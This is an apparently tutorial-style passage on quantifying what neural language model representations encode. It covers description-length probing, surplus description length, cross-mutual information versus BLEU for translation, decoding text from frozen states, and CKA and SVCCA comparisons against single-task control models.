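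Description length was also more stable than accuracy when the researchers changed the random seed. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 to 97.31) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 to 97.48), but its description length was always shorter.

These two tasks are unusually easy to compare because they use the same words, the same 45 labels and the same number of examples, so the uniform code is equally long for both. The tasks researchers want to compare rarely match in this way.

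### Comparing seven tasks

Voita and Titov also probed ELMo on seven tasks from the suite in *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), including coreference (do two expressions refer to the same thing?), semantic role labelling (in "Mary pushed John", who did the pushing?) and relation classification (is one noun the cause of another, or its instrument?). The table shows results for layer 1 with the online code. We can calculate the last two columns from the compression. Bits per label are log₂ K divided by compression, and the share saved is one minus the reciprocal of compression.

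| Task | Labels | Training examples | Accuracy | Compression | Bits left per label | Share of uniform code saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 2,070,382 | 97.8 | 58.8 | 0.09 | 98% |
| Named entities | 18 | 128,738 | 95.0 | 19.8 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Semantic roles | 66 | 598,983 | 91.9 | 16.7 | 0.36 | 94% |
| Phrase types | 30 | 1,851,590 | 86.4 | 15.6 | 0.31 | 94% |
| Dependency labels | 49 | 203,919 | 94.0 | 15.1 | 0.37 | 93% |
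| Coreference | 2 | 207,830 | 92.9 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Relation classification | 19 | 6,851 | 75.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 69% |

Coreference and semantic role labelling have similar accuracy, but their compression differs by a factor of four, so which one looks better encoded depends on the measure. Coreference has slightly higher accuracy and leaves fewer bits per label (0.25 against 0.36), while semantic role labelling has much higher compression and saves a much larger share of the bits. Raw code length would be an even worse way to rank tasks. Relation classification has the shortest code, at 8.8 kbits, because it has so few labels to send.

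The disagreement comes mostly from the number of labels. The uniform code takes 1 bit per label for coreference and log₂ 66, or 6.04 bits, for semantic roles. A probe that reduces this to about a third of a bit therefore saves about 5.7 of the 6.04 bits for semantic roles, but only about two thirds of a bit for coreference. Even labels that are never used can raise compression. If the coreference dataset listed 64 more labels that no example used, the uniform code would also take 6.04 bits per label. The probe would soon learn to ignore the extra labels, and compression would rise from 4 to about 24, well above the figure for semantic roles.

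Label frequency also matters, because the uniform code treats all labels as equally common. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found that 78.33% of the coreference test labels are negative. The labels are imbalanced because Tenney, Xia and colleagues built the dataset by making a negative example of every pair of expressions that the annotators had not marked as coreferent. If the training labels are equally imbalanced, their entropy is only 0.75 bits per label. A code based on label frequencies alone would then be 25% shorter than the uniform code without using ELMo. Measured against the entropy instead of the uniform code, the probe's 0.25 bits per label would be a saving of 67% rather than 75%.

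Semantic roles are not equally common either, so the same correction would lower their 94%. If their label entropy were 3 bits, the saving would be 88%. It would fall to coreference's 67% only if the entropy were about 1.1 bits, which is unlikely with 66 roles. Semantic roles therefore probably still save a larger share than coreference, though coreference still has fewer bits left.

Voita and Titov also probed a version of ELMo with its word vectors intact and all the weights above them randomised, which allows a comparison that doesn't involve the uniform code. At layer 1, the coreference labels took 65 kbits to encode with this version and 51 with the trained model, while the semantic role labels took 365 and 212. Training the upper layers saved 0.07 bits per label on coreference and 0.26 on semantic roles, or 22% and 42% of the random version's code. The saving is larger for semantic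 roles in both units. But this comparison measures what training added to those layers, and for other pairs of tasks the ranking still depends on the unit. Relation classification saved more bits per label than semantic roles (0.45), but a smaller share of the code (25%).

The choice of coding method can also change which model has the shorter code. For coreference at layer 2, the trained model's online code was shorter than the random version's (55 kbits against 65), but its variational code was longer (56.8 against 54.3). Voita and Titov conclude that the two methods agree, which is true of most of their results.

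Ray Choudhury and Kalra dispute that probes based on description length are inherently better. They attribute much of the trouble with accuracy to the datasets, where test examples often repeat training ones. By their count, a lookup in the training data could label 98% of the test examples for part-of-speech tagging but only 3% of those for relation classification. When they removed the test examples that a lookup could label, ordinary probes separated trained models from random ones more clearly on 11 of 17 datasets. Repetition within a training set would also shorten the online code, since the probe has already been trained on many of the words it has to label. Repeated words may therefore explain some of part-of-speech tagging's lead in the table.

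### Why the size of the dataset matters

Description length is a sum over the dataset, so it grows as researchers add examples. If a representation doesn't fully determine the labels, perhaps because annotators made mistakes, each new label adds at least the remaining uncertainty, H(z | h), however good the probe becomes. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that the total then has no upper limit.

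Compression removes the growth in code length, but it still depends on the number of examples. If the researchers in the film-review example collect another 1,600 reviews and the probe still needs 0.4 bits per label, the code for representation B grows from 980 to 1,620 bits. Compression rises from 1.6 to 2.0, because the number of labels doubles while the extra bits needed to learn the task stay the same. Part of speech has about 300 times as many training examples as relation classification, so this effect alone would favour it. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses compression to compare how models encode the features of speech sounds in different languages, with datasets of different sizes, but describes compression as a "strictly relative metric".

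More data can also reverse a ranking. Whitney and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on whether the number of 1s at certain positions in a binary string is odd or even, and the learner doesn't know which positions count. The two representations are the string itself and a copy of the label with occasional errors.

Suppose the string has 100 digits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A learner that uses the copy needs about 0.47 bits for every label. A learner that uses the string needs 1 bit for each label that adds new information about the positions, up to 100 bits in total. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter code with 100 examples (47 bits against nearly 100), but the string gives the shorter code with 1,000 (100 bits against 469).

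The same thing happened when they probed ELMo for parts of speech. With 461 examples, layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 examples, layer 0 had the longest code, at 92,403 nats, and layer 1 had the shortest, at 52,649.

### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues propose to count only the bits spent on reaching a chosen level of performance. Let L(n) be the expected cross-entropy of a probe trained on n examples, and let ε be the highest loss that would count as solving the task. Surplus description length is

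SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε),

summed over n from 1 to infinity. Once the loss falls to ε and stays there, further examples add nothing. With ε set to 0.4 bits, the film-review example gives 70 bits for representation A and 340 for B, and these figures stay the same however many reviews the researchers add.

On ELMo, with a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. Layer 0 never reached the tolerance, so the method gave only a lower bound of 40,883 nats. With only 461 examples, it gave lower bounds for all three layers, showing that there was too little data to choose between them.

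Researchers can compare two representations on one task by applying the same tolerance to both, but comparing two tasks is harder. A tolerance of 0.3 bits is trivial if the label entropy is 0.2 bits, since a probe that knows only the label frequencies meets it. If 0.5 bits of each label are unpredictable, no probe can reach the same tolerance, and the surplus is infinite. Setting the tolerance at a tenth of each task's label entropy would keep it from being trivial, but it could still be unreachable.

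Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as the tolerance. This makes the target attainable, but the tolerance is then a ceiling of the kind used for rescaling scores, and the result depends on how good the large model is. Suppose columns A and B in the film-review table came from two different tasks. With a tolerance of 0.4 bits for both, the surpluses are 70 and 340 bits. If the large model for the second task could only reduce its loss to 0.8 bits, perhaps because it had little training data, that task's surplus would drop to 60 bits and the task would appear easier than the first.

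I can see no tolerance that is neutral between tasks with different losses. Researchers can state a rule for choosing one, and the surplus then measures how much a probe has to learn to meet that tolerance, not how much information the finished probe provides. Learning to assign 66 roles will usually take more bits than learning to assign two labels, even if a representation makes both equally clear.

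Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid choosing a tolerance by using the test loss that the trained model actually reaches:

EDL = online code length − n × final test loss.

Donoway and colleagues developed this measure to study whether fine-tuning a large language model teaches it something new or brings out an ability it already had. It is simpler to calculate than surplus description length, but a value near zero is ambiguous. Random labels give zero on average because the model can't learn anything that generalises, and a task the model has already mastered also gives zero because nothing is left to learn. The value also depends on the training algorithm. They caution that the measure describes predictive compression, "not semantic or representation-level information", so it would be a poor guide to what a frozen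 model stores.

### Recent uses

The online code is still in use. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies description-length probing to gender information, and *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to Chronos, a model trained on time series. The Chronos study updates one probe continually, mixing in older examples, instead of retraining it for each block. By that study's standard, a selective probe should need about as many bits as the uniform code on a control task. The probe on ELMo's word vectors fell far short of this standard, compressing the random tags about 17-fold.

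Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used the online code with five language models, the largest being Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one that placed the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara. A model could answer from the passage or from memory, and they wanted to know whether methods that score the importance of each input token reveal which source it used.

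For each answer, they trained a probe to predict "passage" or "memory" from the five highest importance scores in the passage. The probe's inputs were therefore explanations of the model's behaviour, not its internal representations. They reported mutual information as a share of the label entropy, and added the online code length in bits per answer because mutual information alone is prone to overfitting.

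The two measures showed similar trends. When a single passage contradicted the model's memory, scores from deleting one token at a time typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source, and scores based on the attention head most responsible for the answer removed about 17%. Two widely used alternatives, based on gradients and last-layer attention, removed about 9%. Every method had to predict the same two labels for a given model and dataset, so this comparison avoids the problems that arise when comparing coreference with semantic roles.

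## Translation and other open-ended outputs

The answers in every task so far have been either numbers or labels from a fixed list. A translation is a sequence of words, and Papineni (2002) points out in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that there is no single gold standard to compare it with.

A probe for translation has to produce a sentence, so it must be a text generator, or decoder. A linear sentiment probe contains no information about sentiment until it is trained on labelled representations, and it has only a few thousand weights to store what it learns. A decoder that produces correct Finnish must encode Finnish words, endings and word order, and it may have learned all of this without the representation. Its score therefore reflects both that knowledge and any information it extracts from the model under study.

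### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, proposed the metric that became standard for translation. It compares a candidate translation with one or more human references by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula, here multiplied by 100:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Each pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, counting each n-gram at most as many times as it appears there. BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of a candidate shorter than the reference. Without it, a system could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of.

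Suppose the reference is "the committee will discuss the budget tomorrow morning" and the candidate is "the committee will discuss the budget early tomorrow". Both have eight words, so the brevity penalty (BP) is 1. The reference contains seven of the candidate's eight single words, five of its seven two-word sequences, four of its six three-word sequences and three of its five four-word sequences. The product of these shares is 0.25 and its fourth root is 0.707, which gives a BLEU score of 70.7 out of 100.

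Another candidate, "members take up spending plans tomorrow", means nearly the same thing but shares only one word with the reference. No pair of adjacent words matches, so its BLEU score is 0. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, so a score of 0 is rare, but the words in a valid paraphrase that differ from the reference still count as errors.

### Why BLEU cannot compare two target languages

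Some languages put more meaning into a single word than others. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I will have been programming", which is five words in English but could be one word in a language with enough inflection. If a system gets only the tense wrong, scoring by matching words gives the English version partial credit but the one-word version none.

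The effect on longer n-grams is larger. If a ten-word translation has one wrong word, in fifth place, the shares of matching n-grams from one to four words long are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, and BLEU is 65.8. If another language expresses the same sentence in five words, each combining two of the ten, the same mistake makes the third word wrong. Every three-word sequence contains that word, so none match and BLEU is 0.

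The score also depends on how software splits text into words. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) compared scores for the same translations under several common splitting schemes. The largest difference was 1.8 points, for German to English, where scores ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. The number of reference translations matters even more. One English-to-Finnish system scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two.

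Burmese and Khmer don't put spaces between words, so a rule that splits at spaces can't separate them. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) proposes applying one learned splitter, SentencePiece, to every language. This makes the scoring procedure uniform, but a matching piece of Burmese need not represent as much meaning as a matching piece of English.

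Dividing BLEU by the score of a fully trained system for the same pair of languages partly fixes the problem. If a system trained on half the data scores 24 and one trained on all of it scores 30, the relative score is 0.8. In *Are Mutually Intelligible Languages Easier to Translate?*, Friedland, Zeltser and Levy (2022) used these ratios to compare how quickly systems learned each of the 20 directions among five Romance languages as the training data grew. The ratio is suited to that comparison. As a measure of stored information, it has the weaknesses of any score rescaled with a ceiling, and it equals 1 for every fully trained system, regardless of how well the system translates.

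### Cross-mutual information

Bugliarello and colleagues replaced BLEU with a difference between two cross-entropies. A language model q_LM predicts the target sentence T one token at a time, without seeing the source sentence S. A translation model q_MT predicts the same sentence with the source available. Cross-mutual information, or XMI, is the number of bits that the source saves:

XMI(S → T) = H_LM(T) − H_MT(T | S).

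Each term is the total number of bits for a sentence, averaged over a test set, so a language doesn't score better just because its sentences are divided into more pieces.

Bugliarello and colleagues tested the measure on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in 21 languages. They kept only sentences available in all 21, which left 190,733 for training and 2,000 for testing, so every system had to convey the same content. They trained 40 translation systems, one into and one out of English for each of the other 20 languages. The language models had the same design as the translation systems' decoders, so that the comparison would isolate the contribution of the source. The results for Finnish were:

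| | Finnish to English | English to Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 38.2 | 30.5 |
| Bits per sentence without the source | 154.2 | 158.6 |
| Bits per sentence with the source | 62.0 | 60.6 |
| XMI, in bits per sentence | 92.1 | 98.0 |
| Share of the uncertainty removed | 60% | 62% |

For Finnish, BLEU was almost eight points higher when translating into English, but the source provided about six more bits when translating out of it. Across all 20 languages, XMI was higher out of English, while BLEU was higher into English for every language except French. When the target was always English, which made BLEU scores comparable, the two measures agreed well.

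Bugliarello and colleagues conclude that translating out of English is easier on average. That conclusion depends on the language models as well as the translation systems. True mutual information is symmetric, so English and Finnish sentences contain equal amounts of information about each other. If a is the number of bits the language model wastes through imperfect prediction, and b is the number the translation model wastes, then

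XMI = I(S; T) + a − b.

The six-bit gap must therefore come from a and b. XMI rises, as it should, when a better translation model lowers b, but it also rises when a worse language model raises a. Finnish nouns and verbs have many forms, and 190,733 sentences may be too few for a language model to learn them. If so, some of the apparent advantage would reflect poor prediction of Finnish. The researchers describe XMI as a measure that mostly highlights the models' shortcomings.

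Dividing by the target's uncertainty also changes some of the results. The share of uncertainty removed was higher when translating from English for only 15 of the 20 languages. For German, XMI was higher from English (104.0 bits) than into English (96.5 bits), but the share was slightly lower (62.1% versus 62.6%).

### Why 98 bits against 0.6 does not settle the matter

XMI measures translation and sentiment in the same unit, bits. If the two sentiment labels are equally common and errors are evenly spread between them, a sentiment probe that is 92% accurate provides about 0.6 bits per example. The English-to-Finnish system provides 98 bits per example, but this doesn't show that translation involves 160 times as much stored information.

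These numbers mostly reflect the sizes of the answers. A balanced two-way label holds at most 1 bit, while the Finnish sentence takes 158.6 bits to predict without help. A translation system that provided only 2 bits per sentence would remove about 1% of the uncertainty and be useless, yet it would score twice as high as a perfect sentiment probe.

When sentiment and translation are compared on the same text, the definitions of the tasks determine which one a representation can contain more information about. Suppose a good translation of a film review always reveals whether the review is positive. The sentiment label can then be computed from the translation, so by the data-processing inequality a representation can't contain more information about the label than about the translation. This holds for every model, including one never trained on a second language.

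Counting per token doesn't help much, because nothing about the two tasks determines whether one sentiment label corresponds to a token, a character or a whole sentence. Suppose the average Finnish sentence has 40 tokens and 170 characters. The 98 bits are then about 2.5 per token, which is more than the 0.6 bits for a sentiment label, but about 0.58 per character, which is slightly less.

The two results are nearly equal as shares of the target's uncertainty, at 62% for translation and 60% for sentiment. A sentiment probe with 95% accuracy would provide 0.71 bits, a larger share than translation's. Using shares removes the advantage of longer answers, but a share still measures how completely the target is predicted, not the amount of information. The Finnish figure also comes from a system trained to translate, not from a probe.

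### From translation systems to frozen representations

To apply the same subtraction to a frozen model, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on each source sentence and record its representations.
2. Train a decoder to predict the reference translation from the representations and the preceding words.
3. Train an identical decoder with the representations replaced by a constant.
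4. On new sentences, subtract the first decoder's bits per sentence from the second's.

The result estimates usable information, with a class of text generators as the predictive family. Work on translation with extra context already uses a similar design. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) extends XMI to measure how much neighbouring sentences add once a system has the source sentence. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) explains that training a single model to work both with and without the context ensures that any difference comes from the context. According to *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024), values from models with different numbers of parameters can't be compared, so the decoder would also have to stay the same across all models and tasks in a study.

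The same decoder could handle sentiment by writing the word "positive" or "negative", so that both tasks would share an output layer.

A stronger baseline could also replace the blank input. *Conditional probing* trains one probe on a word-vector baseline joined to the representation, and another on the same baseline joined to zeros. For sentiment, ELMo's two upper layers added 0.17 and 0.13 bits to what its word vectors provided. A translation probe could use the source sentence's word vectors as its baseline to measure what the model's later processing adds.

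The choice of baseline matters a lot for generated text. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to reconstruct passages of up to 512 tokens from one frozen vector, the last token's final representation. The score was the share of uncertainty removed relative to a uniform guess over the vocabulary. A small transformer trained to predict the next token scored 0.31, and an identical transformer with random weights scored 0.264. Relative to the random version's loss, training the transformer reduced the uncertainty by only 6.5%. Part of both scores comes from word frequencies, which a uniform guess ignores.

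Recovery was much better from an autoencoder, a model trained to reproduce its input, which scored 0.62. Badger concludes that a decoder can feasibly recover little of the input from language models' final vectors. This doesn't contradict the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, which places no limit on the decoder.

### The words already revealed

When researchers calculate a sentence's cross-entropy, the decoder sees the correct preceding words as it predicts each word, which makes the next word easier to guess. Badger measured this effect with a copying test, in which a decoder had to repeat a passage using vectors that summarised it. A decoder that could see the preceding correct tokens would get about 42% of the next ones right with no memory of the passage. With vectors from a frozen autoencoder, decoders reached 83% when they could see the preceding tokens and 53% when they couldn't.

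This is a serious problem for raw accuracy, but XMI largely avoids it because both decoders receive the same preceding words. Suppose the target contains "Rio de Janeiro". Without the representation, the decoder gives "Rio" a probability of 1/1,024, a loss of 10 bits. With the representation, the probability is 1/4, a loss of 2 bits. Both decoders then predict "de" and "Janeiro" with almost no loss, so XMI credits the representation with 8 bits for "Rio" and none for completing the name.

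The differences at each position add up to the information about the whole sentence. This sum doesn't measure the decoder's performance when it translates on its own, because one wrong word can then cause errors in later words.

### One reference among many

Scoring against a single reference translation seems to penalise a model for every valid alternative. Suppose a representation fully specifies a sentence's meaning, but the translator made ten independent choices between two equally good wordings. Even a perfect decoder using that representation would need 10 bits to encode the reference.

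In XMI, those 10 bits appear in both terms, because the decoder without the representation can't predict the translator's choices either. The bits cancel if both decoders estimate them equally well. The objection that rules out BLEU as a measure of information is therefore only a minor problem for a difference in bits.

Dividing by the target's uncertainty doesn't remove the effect of free wording choices. If 40 of the 60.6 bits left over in the English-to-Finnish case came from such choices, the system would have obtained 98 of an attainable 118.6 bits, or 83% rather than 62%. Sentiment labels leave much less room for equally correct alternatives, so comparing the tasks by shares puts translation at a disadvantage of unknown size.

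### Text generated from frozen states

Several recent studies have trained decoders on frozen representations to reconstruct or continue a text, but not to translate it. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover 16-token Wikipedia passages from one last-token representation. They trained a small adapter to turn the representation into 16 input vectors for a second, frozen language model, which generated the text. The single-word overlap between the output and the original (ROUGE-1, from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, depending on the models.

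The decoders often preserved the kind of text but changed the details. One passage introduced a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, which the reconstruction changed to 14 films and the 80th Academy Awards. With 64-token passages, word overlap fell to 0.36, but a language model judge still gave the outputs 0.82 out of 1 for staying on topic. The amount of information that seems to survive therefore depends on whether the score measures exact words or the general subject.

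To check that the decoder was not inventing plausible Wikipedia text, the researchers trained another adapter on representations paired with unrelated passages. The overlap in word order (ROUGE-L) fell from 0.474 to 0.076, and the training loss rose from 1.329 to 3.078. This control is close to the blank decoder in XMI, since mismatched representations contain no information about the target. The difference in loss can't be converted directly into bits of usable information because these are training losses and because the researchers used label smoothing, which changes the loss by discouraging overconfident predictions.

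The decoder also affected the result. From the same representations of Mistral-7B, a 3-billion-parameter decoder recovered more words (0.52) than a 32-billion-parameter decoder from another family (0.47). Researchers who used different decoders for translation and sentiment could easily mistake a gap like this for a difference between the tasks.

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's state at a paragraph break contains information about the next paragraph. Their more successful method used a linear map to turn Llama 3.2 3B's states into vectors that a separate, fixed decoder converted to text. For comparison, they had the model write the paragraph with no context, or given only the paragraph's first few tokens. The decoded text had an average similarity of 0.55 to the original paragraph, compared with 0.20 for no context and 0.50 for five revealed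 tokens.

Expressing a result as an equivalent number of revealed tokens is intuitive and accounts for what a language model can guess by itself. But the equivalent number depended on the scoring. The linear method did better than ten revealed tokens at matching the broad subject (76% of paragraphs against 51%), but worse than five at matching moderately specific details (3% against 17%).

### Whether the decoder does the translating

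XMI subtracts the decoder's knowledge of the target language but not its knowledge of how to translate. That knowledge is useless without a source sentence, so it doesn't improve the blank decoder's score. When the representation reveals the source, XMI credits the representation with the full benefit of that knowledge. If the representation were just the English sentence stored as numbers, a strong decoder could translate it, and the representation would appear to contain nearly 98 bits of translation information.

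In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this problem in systems that answer questions about another model's representations. One task was to name the currency of a country mentioned in the input. A decoder trained to read Llama 3.1 8B's representations averaged 64% over six kinds of question. Llama 3.1 8B also averaged 64% when given only the input text and the question.

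They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the representations, and had the language model answer from the reconstruction. On four of the six kinds of question, this did at least as well as reading the representations directly. Success on these questions therefore shows only that the input is recoverable, and the model under study may not have worked out the answer.

In another test, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, that the decoder had never encountered. Both decoding methods they tried scored 0% on every kind of question. When they reversed the arrangement, so that only the decoder had been taught the facts, it answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, since the list of possible answers was short, but the researchers attribute the result to the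 decoder's own knowledge.

Using a weaker decoder limits this problem but can hide information. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) describes speech recognisers that were trained on new languages while their encoders, the parts that process the audio, stayed frozen. With a decoder that could attend to the whole recording, one system reached an error rate of 21.0, close to the 18.2 it reached when every part was trainable. A linear output layer on a different frozen encoder reached only 77.6. The encoders differ, so the decoder may not explain the entire gap, but a linear layer would have been a poor test of what the first encoder could support.

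One compromise for translation, suggested by the linear map in *ParaScopes*, is to have a fluent decoder write the text but receive the representation only through a simple connection. Researchers could then repeat the measurement with the source text's word vectors, or with representations from an untrained copy of the model. If the decoder translated just as well from those, the 98 bits would be little evidence of what the model had stored during training.

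## Comparing a model with single-task models

A translation probe needs a decoder, and its score partly reflects what the decoder already knows. The control-model method needs neither a probe nor an output metric. Its steps are:

1. Train a model on one task only. This is the control model, the standard for what learning that task does to representations.
2. Run the control model and the model under study, known as the experimental model, on the same inputs from that task.
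3. Record both models' representations of every input at each layer.
4. Calculate how alike the two sets of representations are, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat with a new control model for each task.

Zhao and colleagues call the method MOSSA, short for Model-Oriented Sub-population and Spectral Analysis. They borrow the terms "control" and "experimental" from clinical trials, but they compare the two models' representations instead of outcomes. If the representations are very similar, the researchers infer that the experimental model stores what the control model learned. The similarity formula contains no labels or predictions, so the same formula applies to both sentiment and translation.

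### Linear CKA, step by step

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare models by how each one represents the relationships between inputs. If two models represent film reviews in the same way, reviews that are close together in one will also be close together in the other. Comparing the models' vectors number by number would not work, because the fifth number in one model's vectors may have the same role as the 900th in the other's. Their measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), and its simplest version is linear CKA.

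Suppose there are four reviews: a positive one of a comedy (A), a positive one of a drama (B), a negative one of a comedy (C) and a negative one of a drama (D). The experimental model represents each review with one number for sentiment and one for genre, each either 1 or −1. The control model, trained on sentiment, uses 2 or −2 for sentiment and 1 or −1 for genre.

Each model's similarity matrix contains the dot product of every pair of its vectors, calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. If the rows of X are the first model's vectors, one for each input, and the rows of Y are the second model's, the two matrices are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. With n inputs, both matrices are n × n, even if one model has longer vectors than the other.

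**Centring** subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column from each entry, then adds the average of the whole matrix. This is equivalent to subtracting each model's average vector from all its vectors, so a shift that affects every input equally makes no difference. In the example, the averages are already zero.

**Normalised product.** Multiply the corresponding entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by a term that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

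CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The entries for review A are:

| Review A paired with | Experimental model | Control model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| B (positive, drama) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C (negative, comedy) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| D (negative, drama) | −2 | −5 | 10 |

The products add up to 20 for each review, or 80 in total. The squared entries add up to 32 for the experimental model and 272 for the control model, so CKA is 80/√(32 × 272) = 0.86. The score is below 1 because the control model places reviews with the same sentiment closer together than the experimental model does. If the control model had dropped genre completely, CKA would be 0.71.

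Linear CKA can also be calculated from covariances, which measure how far two numbers rise and fall together across the inputs. If ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, then

CKA = ‖cov(X, Y)‖² / (‖cov(X, X)‖ × ‖cov(Y, Y)‖).

In the example, the covariance between the two models' sentiment numbers is 2, the covariance between their genre numbers is 1, and sentiment and genre do not vary together. The numerator is therefore 2² + 1² = 5. The sentiment and genre variances are 1 and 1 in the experimental model and 4 and 1 in the control model, so the denominator is √(1² + 1²) × √(4² + 1²) = √2 × √17, and the result is again 0.86. Because the covariances are squared, the directions in which representations vary most have the most influence on the score.

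Rotating one model's representations doesn't change CKA, and neither does reordering the numbers in every vector the same way or multiplying every vector by the same constant. Stretching only one direction, as was done to the sentiment direction in the control model, does change it. Kornblith and colleagues consider this desirable because image networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that the relative amount of variation along each direction is meaningful.

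CKA's numerator comes from a test of whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator does not estimate mutual information, so CKA is not a measurement in bits.

### SVCCA and why the researchers replaced it

Zhao and colleagues first used a different similarity measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *SVCCA*. The first step discards the directions in which each model's representation varies least, since these are mostly noise, and keeps enough to account for 99% of the variance. The second step finds a weighted sum of the first model's remaining directions and a weighted sum of the second model's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until one model has no directions left. The score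 is the average of these correlations.

For the four film reviews, SVCCA gives a score of 1, compared with 0.86 for CKA. SVCCA's first step keeps both directions, and its second step cancels the stretching by giving the control model's sentiment number a smaller weight.

This freedom to choose weights becomes a problem when there are few examples. With three inputs and three independent directions, there is always a weighted sum that exactly matches any three values. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations must give the same score to every representation with as many independent dimensions as there are examples. SVCCA's first step reduces the number of dimensions, but many can remain. Zhao and colleagues switched to CKA because Llama 2 7B's vectors have 4,096 numbers and some of the datasets in the 2024 study had fewer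 examples.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten image networks with the same design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, but only 9.9% and 15.1% of the time with two versions of SVCCA, about as good as guessing. When they repeated the test on transformers, the type of network used for language models, every measure did reasonably well, so small datasets are the stronger reason to prefer CKA for language models.

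Small samples can also be a problem for CKA, because they can make the ordinary estimate too high (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Zhao and colleagues found no clear correlation between the size of each task's dataset and its CKA score.

### Where the method began: five kinds of product review

Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in their 2022 study of text domains. They trained BERT models to fill in missing words in Amazon reviews of books, clothing, electronics, household goods, and films and television. The experimental model trained on 10,000 reviews from each category, and each control model trained on the 10,000 from a single category. All the models started from scratch because the published BERT's training text already covered many domains.

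The experimental model and the control model for books started with identical weights, so their similarity was 1 at every layer before training. During training, the similarity fell further in the higher layers than in the lower ones. The researchers concluded that the experimental model stored more domain-specific information in its lower layers.

Some of this difference could come from the structure of the network. Each layer adds a nonlinear step, and SVCCA detects only linear relationships, so scores tend to fall with depth. To estimate this effect, Zhao and colleagues compared all 45 pairs of ten models with random weights. On average, the score for the last layer was 0.139 lower than for the first. The drop was 0.428 when they compared the trained experimental model with the books control. If the effect is equally large in trained models, depth alone explains about a third of that drop.

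The experimental and control models became less similar with more training data. Wider models had more similar first layers but less similar last layers.

The result for the last layer depended on which words were compared. On words found almost entirely in one category, wider models trained on plenty of data became more similar to the control, the opposite of the overall trend. This did not show in the overall score, which mostly reflected common words. General words appeared 7,696 times on average, compared with 75 for words specific to books. Similarity scores, like probing scores, therefore depend on the mix of inputs.

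As a check, they listed the five words nearest to "Macintosh" in each model's first layer. The lists for the half-width experimental and electronics control models had only "linux" in common, while those for the full-width models shared "linux", "mac" and "xp". This matches the rise in first-layer similarity, though it is only one of a handful of examples.

A low score could mean that the experimental model can't store domain-specific information or that it doesn't need to. To tell which, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking whether the model performs satisfactorily on that domain. They acknowledge that the answer is subjective. Answering the question also requires a measure of performance, which brings back the problem of choosing an output metric.

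### More than 60 tasks in Llama 2

In their 2024 study, Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B using Flan, a collection of more than 60 language datasets in 12 clusters of related tasks. Flan turns every example into a written instruction, using ten templates for each dataset.

The researchers made a control model for each dataset by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 for up to 10,000 steps. They used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. They also fine-tuned one copy on many tasks together for up to 100,000 steps. The experimental model was either this multi-task model or the original Llama 2. At each of the 32 layers, the researchers used linear CKA to compare the experimental and control models' representations of the last token in each instruction.

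The 2022 control models were trained from scratch, but these control models were all modified copies of Llama 2. When the original Llama 2 is the experimental model, it is compared with fine-tuned versions of itself, so similarity is high wherever fine-tuning changed little.

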